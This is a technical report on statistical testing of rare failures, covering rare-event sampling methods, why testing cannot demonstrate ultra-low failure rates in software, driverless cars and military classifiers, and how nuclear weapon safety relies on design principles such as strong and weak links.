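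Researchers have tried using more flexible sampling distributions when failures occur in more than one region. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) shows a case in which ordinary importance sampling wastes many draws in the gap between two failure regions, and uses a learned transformation of the inputs to place more draws in the regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with multilevel splitting.

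### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* turns one rare event into several common ones. In the one-sided example, the tester can reach 4.75 in six steps, each with a conditional probability of 0.1:

| Level | Sensor error above | Share of ordinary draws that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 1 in 100,000 |
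| 6 | 4.75 | 1 in a million |

The tester starts with 1,000 ordinary draws, sets the first level so that 100 of them exceed it, and discards the rest. The tester then copies the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again and moves each copy by small random steps. The tester undoes any step that falls below the level, and accepts or rejects the others by a rule that keeps the copies in the proportions in which such inputs occur in use. The second level is set so that 100 of the new draws exceed it, and the process repeats. When a tenth of the draws pass the sixth level, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million.

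If the random steps made the copies fully independent, achieving a 10% error would take about 5,400 draws per level, or 32,400 in total. In practice, the copies remain somewhat alike and each random step requires another simulator run, so the total number of runs is higher, though still far below 100 million. The method dates from 1951, and later versions, called *subset simulation* and *adaptive multilevel splitting*, set the levels automatically, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014).

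Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted splitting to neural networks, for example to estimate what share of small changes to an image change the label the network gives it. They preferred splitting to importance sampling because images have so many variables. The weight of a draw in importance sampling is roughly a product of one ratio per variable, so with thousands of variables a few draws can carry almost all the weight. If the network never fails, splitting keeps producing inputs closer to failure without end, so they added a rule that stops the run and reports zero once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

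Splitting can miss failures too. Suppose 1 ordinary draw in 5,000 starts on the only path to a second failure region. The first 1,000 draws would all miss that path 82% of the time. The method also needs a score that gives some warning of failure. It would be little help in finding a backdoor if the classifier's score stays normal until the complete trigger appears.

### Savings in practice

Studies of real systems report much smaller speed-ups than the roughly 180,000 in the normal example. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated self-driving car on two kilometres of California highway. Five other vehicles drove according to models learned from recorded traffic, and each run was scored by its shortest time to collision. Under the learned distribution, the other vehicles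 boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, the standard error from 100,000 runs was about 37% smaller than with plain simulation, equivalent to two and a half times as many runs. The problem had about 500 variables, and the team had to restrict the search to keep the weights stable.

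More recent studies have mostly concerned language models. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and used the cross-entropy method to learn which values caused errors. For one model, 82% of the errors on one problem occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. When errors were this concentrated, the method greatly reduced the work required, by a factor of up to 156. But in 28 of the 52 cases at one setting, the reduction was less than threefold, and in a few there was none. They calculated these reductions for the best combinations of training and test sizes, which a tester would have to choose in advance. They also left out problems on which they saw too few errors, and a buyer testing a very reliable component would often see too few as well.

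Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the request fixed and estimated how often a model's random word choices lead to a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but for 74% of them it gave a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts. For q they used an unsafe version of the same model, made by altering its internal activations, and weighted each answer by how probable it was under the original model.

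The method matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides the weakest evidence for the rarest failures. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a vendor may refuse. In addition, the probability for one request is a poor guide to the probability for similar ones. One model's estimated chance of answering a request about spreading xenophobia rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings.

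Testers can check an estimate of a very small probability only if someone has also run enough plain simulation to measure that probability directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, did this for small models. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find outputs with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best overall. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, because none of the inputs it sampled produced them.

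Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the network's internal activations instead of its text inputs. It avoided many of these zeros and was usually closer to the true value than the best other activation-based method. That other method tended to overestimate, but it scored better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. Such scoring may be more relevant to an acceptance test, since an underestimate can lead the buyer to accept a bad component.

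### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

A program that quickly finds a failure lets engineers correct it, but doesn't show how often the failure would occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes falsification, which looks for individual failures and usually covers a limited part of the failure region, from estimating the failure probability.

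Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for failures in commercial software for self-driving trucks. In their simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The results were very different depending on how they chose the noise:

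| How they chose the noise | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| At random from an assumed distribution | 2,000 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards collisions | 300 | 94.6% |
| A generative model trained on the closest calls | 300 | 3.1% |

Only the random runs support a claim about the truck's failure probability. If real noise follows the assumed distribution, the chance of a collision in this scenario is below 0.15% at 95% confidence. The 94.6% measures how good the program was at causing collisions, nearly all of which followed one pattern. The generative model found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and needed noise that was much less improbable.

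A tester can use a search for failures to estimate the failure probability if they can compute the ratio of each input's probability under the operational profile to its probability under the search. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding failures can be turned into importance sampling in this way. Missed failure regions are a particular concern here, because a program rewarded for causing failures may keep producing the first kind it finds instead of searching for others.

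Another approach is to extrapolate from near-failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each of several hundred requests was to produce a dangerous answer and used the ten highest values to predict the worst case among many more requests. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. About a third of their forecasts of the worst request's risk were too low. The method assumes that the later requests come from the same distribution as the first.

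### Whether the simulator fails where the real system would

Rare-event methods mostly simulate unusual scenes, for which developers usually have the least real data to check the simulator against. If the simulator draws thin smoke as an even grey layer, a search may find hundreds of failures that real, patchy smoke would never cause, and miss failures that it would. Warner and colleagues say they did not explore the gap between their simulation and reality.

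The two kinds of error affect the estimate differently:

p in the field = s × p in the simulator + m

Here s is the share of simulated failures that would also occur in the field, and m is again the chance of a field failure that the simulator shows as a success. Testers can estimate s by staging a sample of the simulated failures on a range. They must choose the sample in proportion to the weights f/q, because the failures easiest to stage may not be typical. If 12 of 20 staged failures recur, s is between 39% and 78%, with 95% confidence in each limit.

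Staging simulated failures provides no information about m, and showing that m is below 1 in a million would take the 3 million field trials that the simulation was meant to replace. A simulator's estimate of 1 in a million therefore depends on the simulator, and no practical number of pass/fail results can remove that dependence.

Splitting allows a partial check of the simulator and the assumed profile if testers can calculate the score in the field. For the drone, the score might be how close the classifier came to choosing "military". In 3,000 ordinary field demands, about 300 should pass the first level, 30 the second and three the third. If 90 pass the second, either the simulator or the assumed profile is wrong. If the counts match, they support the estimate down to about 1 in 1,000, but the remaining factor of 1,000 depends on the simulator.

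Assessors can also use records from vehicles in service to compare a safety monitor's decisions with what happened next on the road, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. This works when the monitor did not intervene. If it braked, the assessors have to simulate what would have happened without braking, so the check depends on a simulation model.

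### Whether rare inputs are as rare as assumed

Even a perfect simulator gives the wrong answer if the tester draws from, or reweights to, the wrong profile. O'Kelly and colleagues note that the probability means something only to the extent that testers can estimate the distribution of traffic. Very small probabilities are especially sensitive to its tails. If the tester assumes a normal distribution in the sensor example, the true chance of an error above 4.75 could be quite different:

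| True distribution of sensor errors | Chance of an error above 4.75 |
|---|---|
| Normal, as assumed | 1 in a million |
| Normal, with a standard deviation 10% larger | 8 in a million |
| Normal, with a standard deviation 20% larger | 38 in a million |
| Heavier tails, with the assumed standard deviation (Student's t, five degrees of freedom) | 840 in a million |

Parulekar and Liu ran into a similar problem. Their method worked much better when they assumed tails heavier than a normal distribution's, and they traced some severe underestimates to tails that still did not match.

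One response is to specify the distribution instead of measuring it. Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as a limit that any acceptable sensor has to meet, so a better sensor should make the truck at least as safe. That is reasonable for a part the buyer can test separately, but a specification cannot limit how often fog occurs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also define their own distribution in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, where they use splitting to estimate how often 12 language models produce extremely long answers to prompts built from random numbers. The distribution is known exactly, which makes it useful for comparing models, but they warn that the results do not estimate how often real users would see such answers.

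Where real inputs matter, testers can check the input frequencies they assumed against logs, often without knowing any true classes. With a log of 800 independent sensor errors, they could detect a standard deviation 10% too large. In a log of 10,000, the heavy-tailed distribution in the table would produce about 18 errors above 4, while the normal distribution would usually produce none. For the drone, testers can also use the weighted failures to decide which frequencies to check first. If most of the estimated failure probability comes from low sun behind thin smoke, and that combination appears in 1 image in 10,000, they could estimate its frequency to within about 10% from a million independent images.

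Logs are much weaker evidence that the profile hasn't left out a rare source of inputs. If 1 sensor error in 100,000 comes from a loose connector and always causes a failure, the failure probability is 11 in a million instead of 1 in a million. Yet a log of 10,000 errors has a 90% chance of containing none from a loose connector.

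## Why testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

Some safety requirements are much stricter than the limits in the drone's contract. In civil aviation, a software failure that could bring down an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Rushby explains this number using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten subsystems, each with ten potentially catastrophic kinds of failure, limiting each kind to one in a billion hours keeps the expected number of such failures over the fleet's life to about one.

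Two papers argued in 1993 that testing cannot show that software meets such a limit: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini.

### The argument of 1993

The argument has five premises:

1. The permitted failure rate is tiny, such as one in a billion hours.
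2. Testers run the software and count failures, without using knowledge of how it works inside.
3. Nothing known before the test justifies strong confidence in the software.
4. The test runs no faster than real use, on a limited number of copies.
5. The buyer needs the answer before the software enters service.

If failures arrive at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, by the rule of three. One copy running day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies would need about 340 years. Butler and Finelli used a limit ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Ten copies that only just met that limit would run day and night for about 114,000 years, on average, before the first failure.

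Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. They started from ignorance, which they represented by treating every failure rate λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours at a given λ is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the possible values of λ gives

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

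When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a 9% chance of running for another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of running for another million. Littlewood and Strigini concede that nobody is this ignorant, but other reasonable ways of representing ignorance do not make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

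Correcting faults during the test doesn't make it practical to demonstrate very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which successive corrections cut one program's failure probability from 98% to 0.08% per input, and extrapolated the trend. The program would have reached their failure-rate limit after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them reduces the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

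Having several teams write separate versions of the software that vote on each output does not avoid the problem. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) showed that testers would then have to demonstrate that the versions fail simultaneously no more often than the whole system is allowed to fail.

Neither paper denies that extremely reliable software can exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody can know software is this reliable until it has been in use for a very long time.

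### Driverless cars and the RAND estimate

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. In 2016 the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) revisited the estimate when the robotaxi company Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles.

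Waymo has since reached RAND's total. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reported 271 million driverless miles in September 2026. The fleet adds about 50 million miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

A fleet passes RAND's test after 275 million miles only if it has had no fatalities. One fatality raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The calculation also assumes that the software never changes and that the fleet's roads are comparable to those on which the human fatality rate was measured.

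The evidence is already strong for more frequent events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 64 crashes, which puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at roughly 1.6 per million miles.

A system with a good average safety record can still be dangerous in particular conditions. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country after repeated incidents in construction zones (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). California regulators had called the cars an "imminent hazard". Hundreds of millions of miles, mostly driven elsewhere, had not shown that the cars could handle freeway construction zones.

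Even this much driving falls far short of the 3 billion hours without a failure that a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 200 million miles a year is 8 million hours, so the fleet would need about 375 years.

### Running the test faster

A classifier can process stored images as fast as the hardware allows, whereas a car has to drive its test miles in real time. Suppose a drone's classifier sees 200 civilian vehicles an hour and is allowed to label one as military at most once in a billion hours. The test then requires it to classify images of 600 billion civilian vehicles without an error. A thousand processors, each handling 100 images a second, could finish in 69 days.

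Someone also has to establish the true class of each vehicle. At ten seconds per image, a thousand annotators working day and night would need about 190 years. Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

They did find that faster testing can work for systems that rarely have to act. If such a system receives one input a month and just meets their limit, testers who can run and check an input in a tenth of a second would see its first failure after only 16 days, on average. However, they would need about 14 million inputs, each a different, realistic demand.

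Testers could generate labelled scenes in a simulator, but the claim would then depend on the simulator's accuracy. They could also have a second AI model label real images, but they would have to assume that the two models do not share rare errors. The test supports the claim only if its inputs are independent, realistic and correctly labelled, however fast the processors are. Nobody has a practical way to check all three conditions for a failure probability of 5 in a trillion.

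### Starting with evidence from before the test

An assessor who already has good reason to trust the software can accept a shorter test, but the prior confidence may have to be very high. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the assessor had to put this chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

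A developer's record is rarely enough to justify such a belief. If ten earlier products made by the same method all met the required standard, and the assessor knows nothing else, there is still a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) that the next one will not. Few developers could even prove that all ten earlier products met the standard.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior, limits how much an assessor has to assume. Zhao and colleagues use it with a single statement of belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the developers met their goal".

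In their driving example, the developers' goal, ε, is a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, or 1.09 in 10 billion miles. The claim is only that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, so the limit, p, is 1.09 in 100 million miles. When the record contains no fatalities, the least favourable prior has two parts:

- It puts the 90% exactly at the goal, because better cars would be even more likely to produce a clean record.
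- It puts the other 10% just above the limit, because cars that only just break the limit are the bad cars most likely to produce a clean record.

Each mile without a fatality then slightly raises the odds that the cars are good. After n such miles,

odds after = odds before × e^((p − ε)n)

An assessor who starts 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the exponential has to reach 19/9, or 2.11. The natural logarithm of 2.11 is 0.747, and dividing this by p − ε gives 69 million miles. An assessor who starts only 10% confident, with odds of 1 to 9, needs 476 million miles to reach the same 19 to 1. RAND's figure of 275 million miles is between these two.

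The strong prior reduces the required testing by 206 million miles, but the claim then depends on whether the 90% prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, that engineers can verify by conventional means. Test miles alone cannot confirm the 90%, because showing directly that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a fatality.

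A single failure can sharply reduce confidence built this way. With one fatality, the same method requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. Under the prior that is now least favourable, good cars almost never cause a fatality (Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one per quadrillion miles), so one fatality is strong evidence that the cars are bad.

Software updates also weaken the claim. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe. The new version then needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is 80% confident, the new version needs about 170 million miles, more than the old version needed.

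### When the failure record lacks detail

An assessor who leaves out important details of the failures can still reach a wrong conclusion, even with a cautious prior. In August 2026 Salako and Muhammad studied a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. They compared a log that records the type of each failure with one that records only that a failure occurred.

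The two logs support the same claim if there are no failures, but can support very different claims after one failure. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, and the assessor wants to return to 95% confidence. If the assessor knows the type of failure, this can take about 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as the assessor would calculate from the less detailed log. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never fail in that way, no number of correct decisions would restore that confidence.

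The less detailed calculation is too optimistic because the type of failure can be important evidence. If good monitors almost never miss a hazard, one miss suggests that this monitor is bad, but that evidence is lost if the log records only "one failure". Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the log and using the lowest confidence that results. Their example uses illustrative targets and worst-case priors, so the factor of 1,000 is not a general correction. The army could avoid much of this problem with little effort by recording whether the drone mislabelled a civilian vehicle or missed a tank.

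### Proving part of the input space safe

Testers need fewer trials if engineers can prove that the software never fails on most of its inputs. Suppose the remaining inputs have a total weight w in the operational profile, and the software fails on a share p_R of them. Then

p = w × p_R

To show that p is below a limit τ, testers only have to show that p_R is below τ/w. At 95% confidence this takes about 3w/τ trials without a failure, all drawn from the unproved part. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, published in September, give these figures for a limit of one in a billion:

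| Weight of the unproved part | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 (nothing proved) | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | none |

One tool divides a program's inputs into regions, tries to prove each region safe or unsafe, and samples inputs from the regions where it can prove neither. It found the exact failure probability for 59 of 126 small benchmark programs. These programs use whole numbers and simple arithmetic, and the tool would not work on an image classifier. To prove a classifier correct, engineers would also need a mathematical definition of which images show a civilian vehicle, which nobody has.

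The method could still help with the conventional software around a classifier. Suppose the drone is allowed to release a weapon only inside a marked zone, and only 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it sees are there. If engineers prove that the release software enforces the zone, testers can concentrate on vehicles inside it. They would then need about 3,000 vehicles from the zone without an error, instead of 3 million from everywhere, to show that fewer than 1 in a million of all civilian vehicles would be wrongly struck.

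This claim depends on the proof and on w. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Here, an enemy who falsifies the drone's position signal could make it release a weapon outside the zone. Ray and Thakkar assume that the tester knows the input distribution exactly. If refugees crowd into the zone and w rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the same test supports a limit of only 1 in 100,000.

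Littlewood describes another way to combine testing and proof, for a complex system with a simple backup. If tests show that the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and an assessor gives the backup a 1% chance of having any fault, both will fail together on at most about 1 demand in a million. This result assumes that the main system's failures are unrelated to whether the backup has a fault.

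### Fielding in stages

The buyer can also gather some of the evidence after the system enters service. The operator starts with a few copies and adds more as those in use continue to run without failures. Salako and Muhammad describe a version called "confidence bootstrapping", which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed in 2022. At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the probability of getting through the next period without a failure, and the operator uses that bound to decide how many more copies to deploy.

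Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows the limits of staging without prior evidence. Suppose a drone fleet has flown 1,000 hours without a failure, and the army sets the length of each new stage so that the fleet has a 90% chance of completing it without one. The first stage can last 111 hours, and each later stage can be about 11% longer than the one before. The fleet would need 66 stages to reach a million hours, and its chance of completing them all without a failure is only 1 in 1,000.

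Staging gives the army a chance to stop after the first failure, before thousands of drones with the same fault are in use, but it doesn't make a failure less likely over the same total number of hours. It only helps if someone notices the first failure and its consequences are tolerable, and even one strike on a school bus may be unacceptable.

The record from earlier stages is also useful only if the next stage resembles them. Waymo's difficulties in freeway construction zones show that a new setting can bring new failures. The change from peacetime patrols to war is much larger, and an army at war may need the whole fleet at once.

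### Where the practical limit lies

Rushby puts the practical limit of statistical software testing at a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, and testers have reached it. According to Littlewood, demonstrating this probability at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers ran a test of this size on the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor.

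That test came after the reactor was licensed. Before licensing, experts had decided that the available evidence did not support the original claim of a 1 in 10,000 failure probability, and they weakened the claim to 1 in 1,000. A reassessment of the plant's overall safety case showed that this was enough. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under British guidance at the time, analysts were also never to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

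The limit varies with the cost of each trial, so military requirements do not divide neatly at 1 in 10,000. The table shows how much evidence without a failure some possible requirements would take at 95% confidence:

| Requirement | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Drone misses fewer than 5% of tanks | 59 tanks | Finding varied scenes |
| Drone labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as armour | 2,995 vehicles | Independent scenes and accurate labels |
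| The same, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 vehicles | The same, near the practical limit |
| Missile interceptor hits at least 90% of the time | 29 intercepts | About $7 billion at past costs |
| Air defence shoots down fewer than one friendly aircraft per million sorties | 3 million sorties | About 73 times the coalition's sorties in Iraq in 2003 |
| Weapon-control software fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | Out of reach |

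Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civilian ones. Sophisticated technology protects soldiers from the enemy, so an army may accept more risk from the technology. Testing can therefore verify more of these requirements, but a failure probability that testing can demonstrate may still be too high for a large fleet.

Suppose an army flies 10,000 drones for 100 hours each, and each drone sees 200 civilian vehicles an hour. The fleet classifies civilian vehicles 200 million times. If the classifier's failure probability is 1 in 10,000, it mislabels civilian vehicles as military about 20,000 times. To bring the expected number of errors below one, the failure probability would have to be below 1 in 200 million. To show that, the classifier would have to be tested on 600 million independent vehicles without an error.

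Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that it does not need such reliable software. For the drone, the army could require a person to confirm each target, or add a physical lock that prevents weapon release whatever label the classifier gives. The army would still have to show that these safeguards work when the classifier is wrong.

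## How nuclear weapon safety reaches one in a billion by design

The United States allows the components of a nuclear weapon at most a 1 in a billion chance of setting it off by accident during the weapon's lifetime. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion weapon lifetimes without a detonation. Engineers who say their weapons meet the limit base that claim mainly on design.

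### The Walske criteria

Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, set the limits in a letter of 14 March 1968, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces. They cover a premature nuclear detonation that component malfunctions cause before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, with no input except specified signals such as those for monitoring:

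| Environment | What it includes | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Expected storage, transport and operation, which the weapon must survive in working order | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal | Conditions such as fires and crashes, after which the weapon need not work fully | 1 in a million per weapon, for each accident or exposure |

Under a companion rule, if an accident sets off the weapon's chemical explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be at most 1 in a million.

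The units matter because earlier figures had been hard to compare. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that some agencies had calculated the probability of a detonation given an accident, while others had multiplied this by the probability of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or to all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Under Walske's wording, a weapon can't meet the second limit just because crashes are rare. If 10,000 weapons each just met the first limit, the chance of any of them detonating in normal conditions would be about 1 in 100,000 over their lifetimes.

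### Goldsboro and the burned circuit boards

In early weapons the nuclear material stayed separate until shortly before use, so an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the material inside and relied on switches to keep firing signals away from it.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute with little damage. Of its four safety mechanisms, one did not work in the air and the breakup defeated two more, according to a 1969 memo by the engineer Parker Jones, reported by Global News. Only a low-voltage switch set to "safe" prevented a detonation. The other bomb fell freely. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

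If each of the four mechanisms had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, multiplying those chances would give a 1 in a trillion chance of all four failing. That calculation would have been badly wrong, because a bomb falling out of a disintegrating aircraft experiences much the same conditions as one the crew drops on purpose. The last switch was not very dependable either, since 25 switches of this general type operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 through equipment malfunction or human error.

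Engineers had also assumed that fire would make a weapon harmless. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) mentions two such assumptions, that soldered joints would come apart and that a short circuit to ground would produce a dud. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, tested these assumptions after two more bomber crashes, in Spain and Greenland. A former head of Sandia's safety department recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) that every circuit-board plastic tested could char and connect circuits that were meant to stay separate. Sandia displayed damaged parts to visiting officials in a "burned board room". It also had production of one new weapon halted after about five units and added fuses to the design.

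### Why safety cannot be tested in

Stevens had grown frustrated with safety studies that gave probabilities as low as 1 in 100 billion without any data that could support them. The department tried to list every way a circuit could fail, using an imaginary electric stove as an example, and found far too many to analyse.

The accident record could not show whether the weapons were safe enough. Donnell counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. Even if these were independent trials of one design, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a detonation per accident would be about 9%. In fact, the weapons varied, and many early ones did not have their nuclear material in place.

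Donnell concludes that it is "impossible to test-in safety". Each test destroys expensive hardware, and the facilities to reproduce some accidents do not exist. Even many tests would leave doubt about accidents nobody had thought of. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, adds that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50% confidence that one safeguard fails less than 1 time in 1,000, and only for one set of conditions. Reaching 95% confidence would take 2,995 tests without a failure.

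According to Stevens, the department therefore stopped asking how a weapon would behave in a fire and asked instead whether it would behave as its designers had predicted. That question is easier to answer by testing. If a part should stop working at 150°C and the danger begins near 600°C, a few dozen measurements can show that the margin is large, without anyone having to observe a rare failure.

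### A fire in a modern weapon

Sandia's approach, *enhanced nuclear detonation safety*, uses four principles:

- **Isolation:** barriers keep energy away from the parts that are essential for a detonation.
- **Incompatibility:** the weapon responds only to energy or information that an accident is very unlikely to produce.
- **Inoperability:** an essential part breaks permanently before the barriers fail.
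- **Independence:** the safeguards do not share causes of failure.

Suppose a bomber carrying such a weapon crashes and burns. Insulation melts, and a loose cable sends current from the aircraft into the weapon. In an older design, that current might have turned a motor-driven switch to "armed". In this design, a closed metal barrier surrounds the firing parts, and current can get through only at small openings covered by *strong links*, which are tough mechanical switches that stay safe when damaged.

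One strong link opens only for a *unique signal*, a complex pattern that indicates a person intends to use the weapon. The weapon doesn't store this pattern, so a short circuit cannot release it from memory. If the wrong pattern arrives, the link locks permanently. The second strong link opens only if there is evidence of an appropriate flight path, which is absent when a weapon is lying in a fire.

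No barrier can survive every fire. In an example from Donnell, the strong link, the barrier that blocks current, fails at 1,100°F (about 590°C). But a *weak link*, a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to detonate, fails at 300°F (about 150°C), so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time current can get past the strong link.

This works only if the weak link gets hot enough to fail before the strong link does. A narrow jet of flame might heat the strong link to 1,100°F while the weak link, a capacitor on the far side, is still cool. Designers therefore place the two in the same thermal environment and check the design against fire from the worst direction.

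### Multiplying the safeguards

If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 1,000, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. With a third such safeguard, the chance that all fail is 1 in a billion. Brewer describes a design with one safeguard for normal environments and two for abnormal ones. Engineers count all three in normal conditions, which gives 1 in a billion, but only the two for abnormal environments in an accident, which gives 1 in a million.

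The weak point is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or flaw defeats several safeguards at once. Let q be the failure probability of each safeguard, and c the share of the first one's failures that also defeat the second. If the remaining failures are independent, the pair fails with probability

c × q + (1 − c) × q²

With q at 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail |
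|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 time in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 time in about 90,000 |
| 10% | 1 time in about 9,900 |

If 1% of the first safeguard's failures also defeat the second, the two fail together 11 times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict. A third safeguard hardly helps if the same causes defeat it too, because all three still fail together about 1 time in 100,000.

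Testing cannot easily rule out a c of 1%. Testers would need to see the second safeguard hold in about 299 failures of the first. If the first fails in 1 of every 1,000 accidents, that would take about 299,000 accidents. Testers can break the first safeguard deliberately, but then they learn only about the causes they chose. Brewer advises making shared causes less likely by using different materials, types of energy, locations and design teams, and having separate reviewers look for hidden connections.

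### Objections and the 1990 panel

Nobody has confirmed the figure of 1 in a billion, and Sandia does not claim to have done so. Brewer's slides describe safety as "asserted" on the basis of physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. In 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told the House Armed Services Committee that analysis and tests gave confidence that a single strong link's chance of failure was below 1 in 1,000 over a wide range of accidents, but that the full figures were "impossible to confirm quantitatively" for every contingency.

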